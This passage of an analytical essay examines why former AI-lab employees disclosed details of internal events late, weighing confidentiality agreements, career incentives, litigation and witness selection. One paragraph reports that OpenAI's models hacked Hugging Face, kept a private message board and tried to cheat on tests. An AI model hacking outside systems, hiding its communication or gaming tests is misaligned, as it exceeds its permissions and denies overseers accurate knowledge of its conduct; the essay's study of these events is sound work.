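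Confidentiality agreements may also deter disclosure less as events get older, even while the agreements remain in force. Adler told his story about erotica four years after the events, and a company has less reason to sue over an old decision than over its next model. If this explanation is right, researchers would be expected to disclose old events more readily than recent ones, even when the same contract covers both.

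Barnes's comment gives a motive for silence that no release letter would remove. She thought signing the exit agreement had probably affected her somewhat, mainly because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word so that labs would trust her with confidential information. Her work at METR depended on that trust. A person's next job can therefore affect whether they speak publicly. Coxon seems to have said nothing publicly about OpenAI until he had also left Anthropic, and Leike went quiet after joining Anthropic. Markov, however, swore a declaration against OpenAI while working at Anthropic. A better test would be to follow people who move from one lab to another and then leave the industry, and see when they start to talk.

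Compelled documents affected far fewer people's accounts, but their effect on those accounts was large. Without the 52-page memo, Musk's lawyer would hardly have known what to ask Sutskever. Sutskever's account is also less open to hindsight because he wrote the memo in 2023. No similar document backs up Kokotajlo's 2026 explanation of why he left. Emails or notes from the time could show whether he remembered his motive correctly or made it sound better.

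Some details emerged only after later events had produced them or made them relevant. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) gives 21 July 2026 as the day OpenAI first disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. A letter the office issued on 9 September already described the agents' private message board and their attempts to cheat on tests. Kokotajlo told the Senate about the attack on 30 September, so no contract can have delayed him. The same explanation fits Adler's story, which became relevant when OpenAI reversed its policy on erotica, and the amicus brief, which followed the plan to restructure. Readers can check this explanation for any detail by comparing when the speaker learned of it with when it first became newsworthy.

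The effects of legal advice and of acting as a group are harder to assess. Lawrence Lessig was advising 15 former OpenAI employees by the summer of 2024 and may have told some of them what they could safely say. Acting together also reduces each person's risk, since a company that sues one of twelve signatories looks vindictive. But Saunders had signed the open letter and appeared on a podcast with Lessig well before he published his specific claims, so neither explains the whole delay. Knowing when people first consulted a lawyer would help, but those dates will probably stay private.

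A litigant's interests influence which details witnesses give more than how many they give. Musk's side wanted evidence that Altman was dishonest and got it from Murati and Sutskever. OpenAI's lawyer then drew equally specific answers from Sutskever about how little he had checked, and about Toner. Because Sutskever gave details to both sides, there is less reason to suspect tailored testimony than if only friendly questioning had produced them.

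### Who gets asked

People with something specific to say are more likely to be invited to testify. Council Speaker Julie Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, according to The Straits Times, and Coxon came at her request. Musk's lawyers chose witnesses who would help him. Nobody is known to have called Sharma or Hitzig, and neither seems to have added anything to their first statements. Comparing first statements with later testimony will therefore tend to show accounts growing, because it leaves out most of the people whose accounts didn't grow. Reporters then choose which parts of the testimony to emphasize. Izaguirre's report on a hearing of more than ten hours led with Coxon's line that the companies "Move fast, break things, fix them later", which is memorable but hard to check.

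Counting the total number of details a person has published adds to the problem, because that total can't fall when the person later stays silent. Some growth would therefore appear even if contracts, laws and lawyers made no difference.

A fairer test would start from everyone who left a lab in a given period, including people unknown to journalists. The list used in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* is a start. For each person, a researcher would record whether they had signed a non-disparagement clause, when OpenAI released them from it, and every public statement they had made about the company since leaving, though most would have made none. Suppose the people released in May 2024 became specific more often in the following year than those who had never signed, and the gap was smaller before the release. That would be much stronger evidence that the clause explains the change than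 twenty well-known cases can provide.
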